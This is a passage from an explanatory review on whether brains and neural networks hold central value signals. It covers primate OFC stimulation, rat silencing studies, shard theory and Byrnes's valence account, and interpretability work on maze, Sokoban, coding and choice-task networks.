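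Two monkeys chose between juices while a 50-microamp current ran through the OFC on about half of the trials. Across 96 sessions, their choices shifted as predicted, and the shift was larger when the ranges differed more (correlation of at least 0.34). A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between sessions unexplained, though some of it probably comes from differences in how well the current worked.

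The current might instead have confused the monkeys, leading them to fall back on the juice they chose most often, which tended to be the one with the wider range. But Ballesta and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.45 or more in 31 sessions in which the monkeys chose the two juices about equally often. The bias also tended to follow the ranges when the researchers changed them between consecutive sessions, keeping the same juices and leaving the electrode in place.

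Stronger currents had a different effect in another experiment, where the two offers appeared one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer biased the monkeys towards the second, and the same current during the second offer biased them towards the first, as if it disrupted their estimate of the offer on screen. Current during the second offer also made choices more erratic. Ballesta and colleagues interpret this as interference with the comparison, which can begin only when both offers are known.

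A reviewer objected that strong currents also excite fibres passing through to other regions, and Ballesta and colleagues agreed that they couldn't rule this out. A follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamps, too little to spread far. Choices still became more variable when the current came during the second offer, but not during the first. The current did not change the exchange rate between the juices, slow the monkeys down or increase their errors. This is better evidence that the comparison takes place at least partly in the OFC.

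The stimulation results and the rat results are compatible, since extra activity in the OFC could bias a choice that the animal could also make without the OFC. Another reviewer of the stimulation study drew a similar conclusion from experiments on monkeys with OFC damage, which suggest that the region contributes to choice but isn't critical to it.

The bias towards the juice with the wider range remains the best causal evidence for value signals in the OFC, because it follows from the behavior of cells that track offer values. But the bias doesn't require those cells to use a common currency, since each group of cells tracks the value of a single juice.

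### People with damage to the vmPFC

If the vmPFC held the brain's only common scale of value, people with damage there should have trouble judging how much they like things. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews studies of such patients, whose damage can also include the OFC. The patients rated complex things reliably, but based their ratings on different qualities than other people did. They gave less weight than usual to how competent a political candidate looked and to the emotion in a painting, but about the usual weight to a candidate's attractiveness and a painting's visual balance.

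Evidence is mixed on whether patients with damage to a value region make consistent choices. Several studies found that these patients were more likely than other people to prefer A to B and B to C but choose C over A. Another found that people can form coherent preferences without this region. When patients chose between artworks, their choices were no more random than other people's. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that the region may matter less for forming values than for organizing preferences from memories of past choices.

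They also suggest why patients neglect some qualities and not others. A viewer can see balance directly in the painting, but to judge its emotion they have to combine the characters' expressions with what is happening around them. Pelletier and Fellows tested this idea with invented objects called fribbles, which have a body and several appendages. Suppose a fribble with a round head and a long tail is worth 80, as is one with a pointed head and a short tail, while the other two combinations are worth 20. The chooser has to recognize the combination, because each head and each tail appears in one object worth 80 and one worth 20, so no separate values for the heads and tails can add up to the right totals.

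Patients with vmPFC damage had trouble choosing between objects whose value depended on the combination of their parts, but chose normally when each part had its own value and the values could be added. Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2020), in *The value of the whole or the sum of the parts*, then scanned 42 healthy people as they bid for similar objects. Both the vmPFC and the perirhinal cortex, a region that helps people recognize complex objects, tracked value when it depended on the combination. Neither was engaged in this way when people could add up the values of the parts.

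This fits poorly with the idea that the vmPFC adds up the values of separate attributes, because the patients could still add them. But the experimenters had taught participants a price for each part, and in the scanning study they told people to add the prices. Adding prices may involve ordinary arithmetic more than any sense of what an object is worth. The experiments show more clearly that some values can't be broken down into attributes, and that the vmPFC helps people work them out.

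### A map of the task

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that value is a by-product of what the OFC does. They propose that the region represents the structure of a task, including which situation the animal is in, what leads to what, and facts the animal has to remember because it can't currently perceive them, and that the brain can work out value from this representation when needed. Hayden and Niv also doubt that the OFC assigns values by default, but Zhou and colleagues offer a specific alternative.

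Some of their evidence comes from an experiment that recorded OFC neurons while rats smelled two alternating sequences of odours. At some positions the odour and the reward were the same in both sequences, so a value signal would have been the same too, but the neurons still distinguished the sequences. In another odour task, OFC neurons encoded both the current value and the position in the sequence, and the two signals were separable. The account therefore does not deny that value signals exist in the OFC.

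Better evidence comes from disrupting the OFC when no reward is involved. In these experiments, a rat repeatedly hears a tone followed by a click, and neither brings food. Later it learns that the click brings food. A normal rat will then expect food after the tone too, although the tone and food have never occurred together. When researchers silenced the OFC during the first stage, rats later failed to make this inference. That stage involved no reward, so the loss of a value signal does not easily explain the failure.

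The devaluation experiments fit either account. A rat might fail to adjust because it has lost the link between the cue and the food, or because it can't compute the food's new value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they rely on experiments without rewards. But the task-structure account, though broad enough to fit many kinds of neural response, doesn't obviously predict that a small current will push monkeys towards the juice with the wider range of values.

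### New choices and familiar ones

Rats seem to need the lateral OFC to work out or revise a preference, but not to repeat a familiar choice. The clearest evidence comes from *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first tested whether well-trained rats had just memorized which screen to touch for each pair of symbols. If so, an unfamiliar combination of amounts should have confused them, even when both foods were familiar. The rats handled such offers normally, and silencing either part of the OFC had no clear effect.

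The researchers then paired foods that the rats knew well but had never chosen between. Even normal rats needed dozens of trials to settle on a stable exchange rate. This counts against a simple common currency, because a rat that already valued each food on a single scale should have known the exchange rate at once. However, the comparison was with different rats from earlier experiments, so differences between the animals could explain part of the result.

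Silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) made the rats' early choices between new pairs of foods more erratic and further from the preference they showed the next day. These rats had not fully caught up by the end of a 176-trial session. Silencing the medial OFC had no significant effect. After two more days of experience with a pair, the rats no longer needed the lateral OFC to choose between those foods.

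A change in a familiar food's value can make the lateral OFC necessary again. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019), rats ate one of the two foods before the session. This shifted normal rats' choices, but not always away from the food they had eaten. They chose it more if it was already their favourite. With the lateral OFC silenced, the shifts no longer followed this pattern.

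The timing of inactivation matters in monkeys too. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* reports inactivating area 13, part of the OFC, either before or after monkeys ate their fill of one treat. The monkeys had trouble adjusting their choices when the area was inactivated before they ate, but adjusted normally when it was inactivated afterwards, just before they chose. So they seem to have needed this area to register that the treat had lost value, but not to act on that change. Ballesta and colleagues applied their currents to roughly the same part of the OFC, which is further reason to think that a region can influence a choice without being necessary for it.

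In mice, however, Kuwabara and colleagues found that silencing the lateral orbital cortex during choices between juices made the exchange rates erratic. The mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as last time. The researchers also recorded from the OFC and confirmed that its activity had changed greatly, a check that the rat experiments lacked. Kuwabara and colleagues attribute the effect to the orbital cortex, but because odours signalled the offers and the virus had spread beyond the target, they can't rule out a contribution from regions that process smell. The mice also had experience with only one pair of juices, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that the mice were still in the stage of learning at which rats need the OFC too.

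If familiar choices don't require the OFC, something else must support them. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus as regions with value signals, and notes that manipulating any of them also affects decisions. Gardner and colleagues think that several circuits can each support a well-practised choice, but they have not tested this directly by silencing those circuits together with the OFC.

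Most laboratory tasks may make the orbitofrontal cortex look less important than it is, because animals practise the same choices for weeks. Gardner and colleagues think first choices between new pairs of options are closer to everyday economic choice, where people seldom face the same two options hundreds of times.

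## What theory and the brain evidence predict for trained networks

### What consistent choices imply

Rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) kept trading familiar foods at steady rates, so steady preferences don't show where a chooser stores its values, or whether it stores any. A standard theorem in economics leads to the same conclusion for any chooser, including a language model.

The theorem concerns preferences over a finite set of options. They are complete if the chooser can rank any two options, with ties allowed. They are transitive if a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A utility function can describe any preferences that meet both conditions. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee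 to water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1.

The chooser does not have to contain those scores. It could have memorized three answers (tea over coffee, coffee over water, tea over water), and the scores would describe its choices just as well. Any scores in the same order, such as 100, 7 and 1, would also work. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (*Bridging across functional models*, 2021) find it somewhat ironic that neuroscientists kept reporting value signals in the brain when the economic theory never required any.

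Some simple rules produce inconsistent choices. Suppose a chooser takes the tastier of two snacks if their taste scores differ by more than 1, and otherwise takes the healthier one. Snack X scores 3 for taste and 1 for health, Y scores 2 and 2, and Z scores 1 and 3.

- Between X and Y, the taste gap is only 1, so the chooser takes Y, which is healthier.
- Between Y and Z, the taste gap is again 1, so it takes Z.
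- Between X and Z, the taste gap is 2, so it takes X.

Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. No utility function can describe this cycle, because X's utility would have to be both lower and higher than Z's. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) defines the general rule, in which the chooser goes through the criteria in order and decides by the first one on which the options differ by more than a fixed threshold. The psychologist Amos Tversky used such a rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) to design options that would lead people into cycles.

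Cycles may be rare in practice. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals. But a chooser can avoid cycles without computing a total value for each option. Suppose it compares two options by adding up their attribute differences, with taste counting double. If X leads Y by 1 on taste and trails by 1 on health, its net lead is 2 − 1 = 1. If Y also has a net lead of 1 over Z, then X's net lead over Z is the sum of the two, 2, so Z can't beat X.

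This works for any fixed weights. The net lead of one option over another always equals the difference between their weighted totals. These differences add up to zero around a loop of options, so they can't all be positive. The totals here would be 7, 6 and 5, but the chooser never calculates them.

The guarantee depends on counting each gap in proportion to its size. If the chooser squares taste gaps and multiplies health gaps by 1.5, Y beats X by 1.5 to 1 and Z beats Y by the same score, but X beats Z by 4 to 3. Tversky analysed a broad family of these rules, called additive difference models.

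Cyclic preferences don't prove that a chooser lacks totals, either. Pessiglione and Daunizeau simulated a small neural network that builds a value for each object from its attributes and can represent the current object's value alongside the previous one's. When they damaged the network, its preferences became systematically intransitive. We can't tell whether a language model stores totals just from how often it contradicts itself.

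### Inferring values from probabilities

Language models produce a probability for each possible next word, and these probabilities seem to measure value more finely than a record of which option the model chooses. Reinforcement learning has a formula for converting probabilities into values.

In that field, Q is the reward a system can expect if it takes a particular action and carries on from there, while V is the value of its present situation. A soft-optimal policy takes actions with higher Q more often, but doesn't always take the best one. Its temperature determines how much randomness remains. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, begin with the standard formula:

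probability of an action = exp(Q / temperature) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(Q / temperature) over all the available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

log probability = Q / temperature − log Z

Defining V as temperature × log Z then gives:

log probability = (Q − V) / temperature

V is the same for every action in a given situation, so it cancels out when one action's log probability is subtracted from another's. Suppose the temperature is 1 and a system takes one action with probability 0.73 and another with probability 0.27. The logarithm of 0.73 / 0.27 is about 1, so their Q values differ by about 1. They could be 1 and 0, which makes V about 1.31, or 101 and 100, which makes V about 101.31. The system would behave identically in both cases, so an observer can recover the difference in Q values but not how good the situation is. The inferred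 difference also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same probabilities imply a difference of about 2.

Fitting the formula is not evidence that a model stores values, because any set of positive probabilities fits it if Q is defined as temperature × log probability. A model that continues "salt and" with "pepper" 73% of the time and "vinegar" 27% of the time has a Q gap of 1 in favour of pepper, but that gap may only reflect how people write. Xu and colleagues present the equations as a reason to look inside a model, not as proof that it contains a value signal. Their intuition is that a sufficiently capable policy may implicitly encode information about value.

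They also give a reason to look for such a signal in only a few neurons. Everything in the activations that bears on whether an answer will turn out to be right can be summarized by a single number, the probability of success, and a few neurons could carry that number. They add that, on one hypothesis about how networks store information, features that are common and important in training tend to get their own neurons. But a weighted sum over thousands of neurons is also a single number, so the argument gives more support for a readable direction than for a small group of neurons.

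Given the derivation, a signal for V would be more surprising, and so more informative, than a signal for the gap between two possible answers. A language model could make all the same choices without a signal for V. But it calculates its output scores directly from its last layer's activations, so a probe there can recover the gap simply because the model is about to give one of the answers.

### Byrnes on valence

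Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the brain does have a central signal. In *Valence series 1: Introduction* (2023), Byrnes calls it valence, meaning how motivating a thought is, not how pleasant. Suppose someone thinks of opening a window. If the thought's valence is positive, the thought persists and the person may get up; if it is negative, the brain discards the thought and looks for another.

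Many systems contribute to this signal. Byrnes compares it to the motor neurons in the spinal cord, which completely determine what a muscle does even though much of the nervous system influences them. So the account is compatible with value-related activity all over the cortex, as long as the results converge somewhere.

The argument for convergence is that an animal has many needs but must decide whether to continue its current plan, so it needs an overall assessment that takes hunger, pain and company into account. Byrnes thinks a learned "critic" provides much of this assessment, using past rewards to estimate whether a thought is a good idea. Innate circuits can also set valence directly, negative in response to pain or positive when a hungry animal eats. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes treats these innate drives as the brain's reward function.

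The main objection is that valence could be another name for whichever thought won. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, and we can't learn about a mechanism from a tautology. A reader asked in the comments whether valence was just an abstraction over competing thoughts, like fitness in evolution. Byrnes disagreed, saying that valence is close to being spikes on specific known axons. In very simple animals, it would be the combined activity of a population of dopamine neurons, though the claim needs many caveats for mammals. Tying valence to specific neurons makes the claim testable, but it is not yet well supported. Another reader, who had spent a career researching dopamine and liked the hypothesis, said the evidence doesn't firmly establish that dopamine signals valence.

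Valence also would not be the brain's only evaluative signal. Byrnes expects narrower learning systems, such as one for controlling movement, to have their own rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, but its author has also proposed that many specialized objectives train different areas of cortex.

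In this account, valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions. Going to the gym might have positive valence when someone thinks of keeping a New Year's resolution, and negative valence when they think of a cold, smelly room. A central value signal in a network could therefore change with the wording of an offer, and the change wouldn't mean the measurement was faulty. People can also imagine a strong motivation that isn't currently controlling their thoughts, just as they can imagine being furious without being furious. A probe might therefore detect imagined valence rather than the valence currently in control.

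Byrnes does not expect current language models to work like this. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that people act because of their past and present rewards, whereas language models get most of their abilities from imitation. A model trained on text in which the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in that context, and it doesn't need to want anything to do so. By contrast, a person who sees someone skateboarding may take up the sport or avoid it, depending on whether they admire the skateboarder.

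Byrnes illustrates the imbalance with invented numbers. A network with random weights might produce a correct difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Prediction then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement. Byrnes says this conclusion may fail as reinforcement learning grows. If it does, there is more reason to expect something like a critic in language models.

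### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from similar premises about the brain but expect nearly the opposite. In their shard theory, values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

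The theory applies to artificial networks too. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* page describes shards as computations that steer behaviour, and says that reward makes a shard more likely to activate on similar inputs later. The theory's best argument for local values is that reward reinforces whatever was active when it arrived, and that activity belonged to a particular situation. Nothing in this process requires the network to express juice and friendship on one scale.

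The difficulty comes when shards conflict. Suppose someone is deciding between staying home, going to the cinema and going to a party. Tiredness favors home, then the cinema, then the party. Love of films favors the cinema, then the party, then home. Thrift favors the party, where the food is free, then home, then the cinema. If each influence gets one vote, home beats the cinema, the cinema beats the party, and the party beats home, each by two to one.

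*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* makes a related argument using Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns the problems of combining several rankings into one. If people have no universal scale of value, they must rely on ranks, which leads to some inconsistency. The influences could avoid the cycle if they had different strengths that added up, but then one unit of tiredness would offset some amount of thrift, so the influences would share a unit. Whether shards share a common currency therefore depends on how their bids to affect the planner combine, which shard theory doesn't specify.

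Fabien Roger raised a more general objection to shard theory, comparing it to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, in which one part of the network chooses moves and another estimates value. Shard theory seems to replace the value estimate with a collection of shards, but it may make the same predictions as a theory in which a neural network estimates value. Such a network can respond to juice in one context and friends in another, and still produce a single number. Telling the two theories apart requires checking whether these responses are combined into a single value before they affect the choice of action.

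The theory also has a problem as an account of people. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a cue or action with reward. But people also pursue plans that span many contexts. Someone on a diet may reach for juice, remember the diet and take water instead. The theory can partly explain this, since a shard for staying healthy could steer a person away from the sweet shop before the shard for sweets becomes active. Still, the more control such long-range shards gain, the less the theory differs from one with central values. One reply in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* said that shards describe current language models fairly well, but are dangerously incomplete as a model of people or of more general AI built from language models.

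### How far the analogy goes

Brains have dedicated reward circuits. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered them in the 1950s, after Olds accidentally placed an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* recounts that rats pressed a lever to stimulate this area until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. Other sites with the same effect turned out to be connected by dopamine neurons. The result shows that a reward signal can override other needs, but not that it accurately measures how much those needs matter.

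A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no obvious counterpart to the brain's reward signal while in use. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its weights, first to reduce prediction errors and later to make rewarded answers more likely. Users don't send the finished model a reward with each request. A person's brain keeps changing, but *Ways LLMs do and don't seem like the human brain* notes that a deployed model's weights are frozen, so anything it learns from a conversation is temporary.

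Brains also need to keep values up to date because bodily needs change. Byrnes suggests that the brain tracks hundreds of innate quantities, including salt level and blood pressure, and a change in one can alter the value of many different things. A language model can represent hunger when a story involves it, but it has no bodily needs that force it to re-evaluate food, sleep and company together.

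Memory may matter even more. A monkey that sees two offers in turn has to remember something about the first, and a single value is compact to remember. A transformer has less need for a single value because it can access its activations for every earlier word that still fits in its input. When it picks between two jobs, it can retrieve both salaries and both commutes and compare them directly.

The same design complicates tests of menu invariance. In current language models, information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at the first option can't depend on the second. A probe that reads those activations would pass the test automatically. A fair test would probe the second option, or probe both after the model has processed the whole menu.

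Finally, a language model learns to imitate many characters. It can better continue a conversation between a miser and a philanthropist if it represents how each would feel about a donation, but neither evaluation has to determine the model's own choices. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes the view that later training selects one helpful character from those a model can imitate, but expresses doubt that this fully explains how AI systems behave. If the view is right, a model might use the same machinery to value things for every character. Its value signal could then be general and concentrated but change completely with the role it is playing.

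Learning to predict text may encourage a common scale of value. Text is full of prices, reviews and trade-offs between unlike things, and a network can reuse a single representation of "good for this person" in many contexts. So the lack of a reward circuit removes one reason to expect a central value signal, but it isn't a reason to think there is none.

### What each position predicts

The table adds a third position, based on Hayden and Niv's view that choosers normally compare options without valuing each one. Byrnes's column applies to a network that has a signal like valence, and Byrnes doesn't claim that current language models have one.

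| Property | One central signal (Byrnes) | Many context-triggered influences (shard theory) | Comparison by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | A direction fitted to choices between tasks also ranks foods and donations, and gives equal scores to options the model likes equally | A direction fitted in one kind of situation ranks options poorly in others | Directions for price or effort carry over to new goods, but no direction for total worth does |
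| Concentration | The same few directions predict choices everywhere | Different directions matter in different contexts | Separate attribute signals meet only when the model picks an option |
| Invariance | Scores survive changes of menu and position, but may shift when new wording draws attention to different aspects | Scores shift whenever the context activates different influences | Scores follow an option's advantage over the alternative, so they change with the menu |
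| Dependence | Removing the signal disrupts choices of every kind | Removing one influence disrupts choices mainly in its own context | Removing one attribute makes the model neglect it and leaves other trade-offs intact |

A successful probe does not prove that a network has a centralized value representation. Suppose a network stores a snack's taste in one activation and its health in another, and compares snacks on each attribute separately. A linear probe fitted to its choices can add the two activations and read 8 for a snack with taste 6 and health 2, although the network never calculated that total. Removing the probe's direction would also disrupt the choices, because it would delete part of both attributes.

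Steering can distinguish these two cases. If the network stores a separate total, then after we raise it, the model should choose the snack more often but still describe its taste and health correctly. If the probe has only combined the attributes, pushing along its direction will change them too. The snack's taste and health scores might rise from 6 and 2 to 8 and 4, and the model should then describe it as tastier and healthier. The push must be small enough to leave the model's other abilities intact.

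Comparing ratings with choices provides another test for a central value signal. Pessiglione and Daunizeau point out that reporting how much one likes a single item requires placing it on a scale, since there is nothing to compare it with. A model therefore has to compute something like a total value to rate an item, but not to choose between items. If a direction found during ratings also controls choices, that favours a central signal. If it affects only ratings, the model may compute totals only when asked for a rating and make choices in some other way.

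Their simulation also shows that averaging across units can hide a concentrated value signal. In the versions that matched the weak overall correlations seen in human brain recordings, an average of about 52% of units became more active as value rose, and the rest became less active. In monkey recordings, the figure was 54%. A neuron outside the simulated network could still read the value as a weighted sum of the units' activity, but in a simple average the opposing responses would mostly cancel.

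In the experiments, rats needed the lateral OFC when they first chose between foods they had never compared, but not after practice. A language model may likewise have learned a stock answer to "tea or coffee?" that needs no valuation. If so, removing a value direction should do more damage to choices between options that are unlikely to appear together in training text, such as debugging a payroll program and writing a poem about lichen.

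## Networks trained toward a goal the researchers know

### Targets, plans and worth

Researchers can't say in advance what a general-purpose language model ought to value, so they have nothing to check a supposed value signal against. If they train a network toward a goal they choose, they can move or remove the goal and see whether the signal changes as it should.

Researchers who train a network toward a chosen goal know what they rewarded, but not necessarily what the network learned. If several goals would have earned the same reward in training, the network may have learned any of them.

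A signal can also follow the goal without measuring its value. Suppose someone is walking to a café for coffee. Their brain might represent:

- the target: the café is on the corner by the bank;
- the plan: turn left at the bridge, then go straight on;
- the worth: the coffee is worth a ten-minute walk, but not a twenty-minute one.

Changing the target sends the walker to a different place, and changing the plan sends them by a different route. Changing how much the target is worth to them affects how far they will walk, or whether they go at all. For example, someone who has just drunk two coffees may not want another, but they still know where the café is.

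### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters. It takes a small image of the maze as input and, at each step, moves in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

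When researchers put the cheese away from the top-right corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Either habit would have earned the reward in training. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path to it. Shard theory predicts this kind of context-triggered influence. Alex Turner, who helped develop the theory, supervised the work.

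About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these by eye and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases. The swap may also have worked in some of the other 60%, since the same move can lead towards both locations. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11% of cases, which suggests that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

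Raising one activation in the channels by hand, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. But some edits failed to redirect it, as real cheese sometimes did, and edits worked less well for squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues scored the edits by how likely the network was to walk straight to the chosen square, adjusted for the length of the path. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. These scores are typical probabilities for each step, so on a ten-step path, a network scoring 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of taking every step correctly, and one scoring 0.695 has a 2.6% chance. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that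 the researchers hadn't found.

The researchers concluded that the network's goal representations are redundant, distributed and retargetable. Several channels carry similar information, no single place holds all of it, and changing that information can make the network go somewhere else.

These channels track the location of a target, the cheese, but nothing in the experiments shows that they track how much reaching it is worth. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and the network often behaved as if there were none. Adding it had no effect, although the network went elsewhere often enough that an increase was possible. That makes sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese,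 because cheese that is already there can't become more present. If it represented worth, adding it should have made the network go for the cheese more often.

A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarizes a master's thesis on a maze with several targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, instead of each object having its own channels.

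The signal has a different level for each good, as a common currency would, but the levels don't seem to behave like values. If they were values, with 4 for the blue key, 3 for green, 2 for red and 1 for the gem, adding 5 to all of them would give 9, 8, 7 and 6, and blue would still win. In the experiment, however, the winner changed when the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer. With no locks in the way, the agent normally went to the blue key first 93% of the time, but after the addition it went to the green key first 94% of the time.

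The thesis explains this differently. Strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations therefore makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. Setting the activations to zero in part of the maze made the agent avoid that part, whichever object was there, which fits this explanation. So these channels also represent targets and record which ones remain. The explanation is incomplete, because lowering the activations made the agent favour the red key. The results also come mostly from one small network at one point in its training.

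### Plans for moving boxes and writing code

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game for looking ahead.

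They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and did the same for the agent's own movements. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. The probes predicted far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network's activations already encoded much of what the agent would do. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, which shows that the network stores each part of the plan in the activations for the square it concerns.

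Bush and colleagues also watched the plans form. The network extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time. In one puzzle, it began with a short route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and found a longer one. Editing the plan changed what the agent did. A revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that Bush and colleagues tested their probes on simple levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. It reports that a more precise edit also changes the agent's actions on hard levels.

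*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds these plans. It also cites evidence that the network benefits from extra computation. Showing it the opening position ten times before it moves raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%.

The probes in these studies decode a plan rather than a value. An arrow pointing left on a square shows which way a box will go, but not how good that move would be. The network must still have some way of distinguishing good routes from bad ones, or it couldn't drop the blocked one. The strength of the activations along a route could serve as a score. That would be a limited value signal, because it would rank ways of solving one puzzle without needing to compare solving the puzzle with anything else.

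Transformers can also represent intermediate goals that nobody labelled for them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained six-layer transformers on records of goal-directed behaviour that didn't mention the goals. Linear probes for the current goal, which is again a target, were about 30% accurate in the early layers and about 50% accurate from the middle of the network.

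With a language model, researchers can set the goal in the prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a coding model to write programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found that 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, carry information about the program's next step. Copying those heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program made the model implement the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time, counting partial versions. The heads' output therefore represents what the code should do, rather than the particular words the model is about to write.

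The 122 heads were sufficient but not necessary. When the researchers hid the description of the next step from all the other heads in the upper layers, the model could still usually write the code. When they hid it from the 122 heads instead, the model did nearly as well as before. Performance fell sharply only when they hid it from a larger set of 250.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the model works out what is left to do by repeatedly rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far, rather than storing its goal as it writes. In support of this, changing what the heads read from the instructions partway through a step made the model switch to a different step. As in Sokoban, the heads carry part of a plan, with no indication of how valuable it is to complete.

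### Networks trained on the monkeys' choices

The tasks that Padoa-Schioppa and others gave monkeys are a better place to look for value, because a network must weigh one good against another to do them well. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, changing only the rewards moved the network's exchange rate between two juices from one-to-two to one-to-four. One part of the system made the choices and another predicted the reward. Units in the part that predicted reward responded to the offers in varied ways, much like neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex.

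*A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which Padoa-Schioppa co-authored, describes networks in which the same 256 units support both the choice and the prediction. The networks received the quantity and probability of each good on offer, but had to learn from rewards what a unit of each good was worth. If good C is worth 2 a unit and good E is worth 1, then four units of C with a 75% chance of delivery are worth 6. The network should choose them over five certain units of E, which are worth 5. After training, all 20 networks chose the more valuable offer in over 90% of test trials.

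Many of the units resembled the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells of the monkey OFC, and they became active in that order during a trial. At the peak, about 40–50% of units were tuned to the main variables, similar to the share in monkeys. But a unit could count as tuned if a variable explained as little as 0.5% of the variation in its activity. Units for which a variable explained at least half of the variation tended to specialize in one variable.

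The networks computed value before they compared it. When the researchers cut the connections among the 256 units, leaving only the inputs, the networks could no longer choose. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, the remaining activity no longer encoded the chosen offer or its value, but it still encoded the sum of the two offers' values and the difference between them. For snacks worth 8 and 7, the sum is 15 and the difference is 1, which is enough to recover both values.

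The exchange rates were stored in the strengths of the input connections. The researchers trained 50 more networks, varying how much one good was worth, and the average strength of the connections for that good's quantity closely followed the value implied by the network's choices (R² = 0.84). In this design, the activations represent what the current offers are worth, but the preferences that produce those values are in the weights, so changing a preference permanently would require editing the weights.

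The networks also seem to have learned a general rule, something close to multiplying quantity by probability. In another experiment, ten networks trained on offers in which the two never varied at the same time, and they still chose well when both varied.

This is the clearest case so far of a network representing value. The signal covers several goods, combines quantity with probability, and affects the choice. Some units were active in all five tasks the networks learned, and silencing them impaired performance on every one. Silencing units that specialized in one task mainly impaired performance on that task. But the shared units may do more than represent value, so the silencing results don't show how much the choices depended on value alone.

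The training made such a signal likely. The networks' reward was a single number that already combined the kind of good and its quantity, and one of their two outputs had to predict it. That prediction closely matched the value of the chosen offer, which units came to track. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce OFC-like units when it rewards a network on one scale, but not that a network trained to predict text would develop them.

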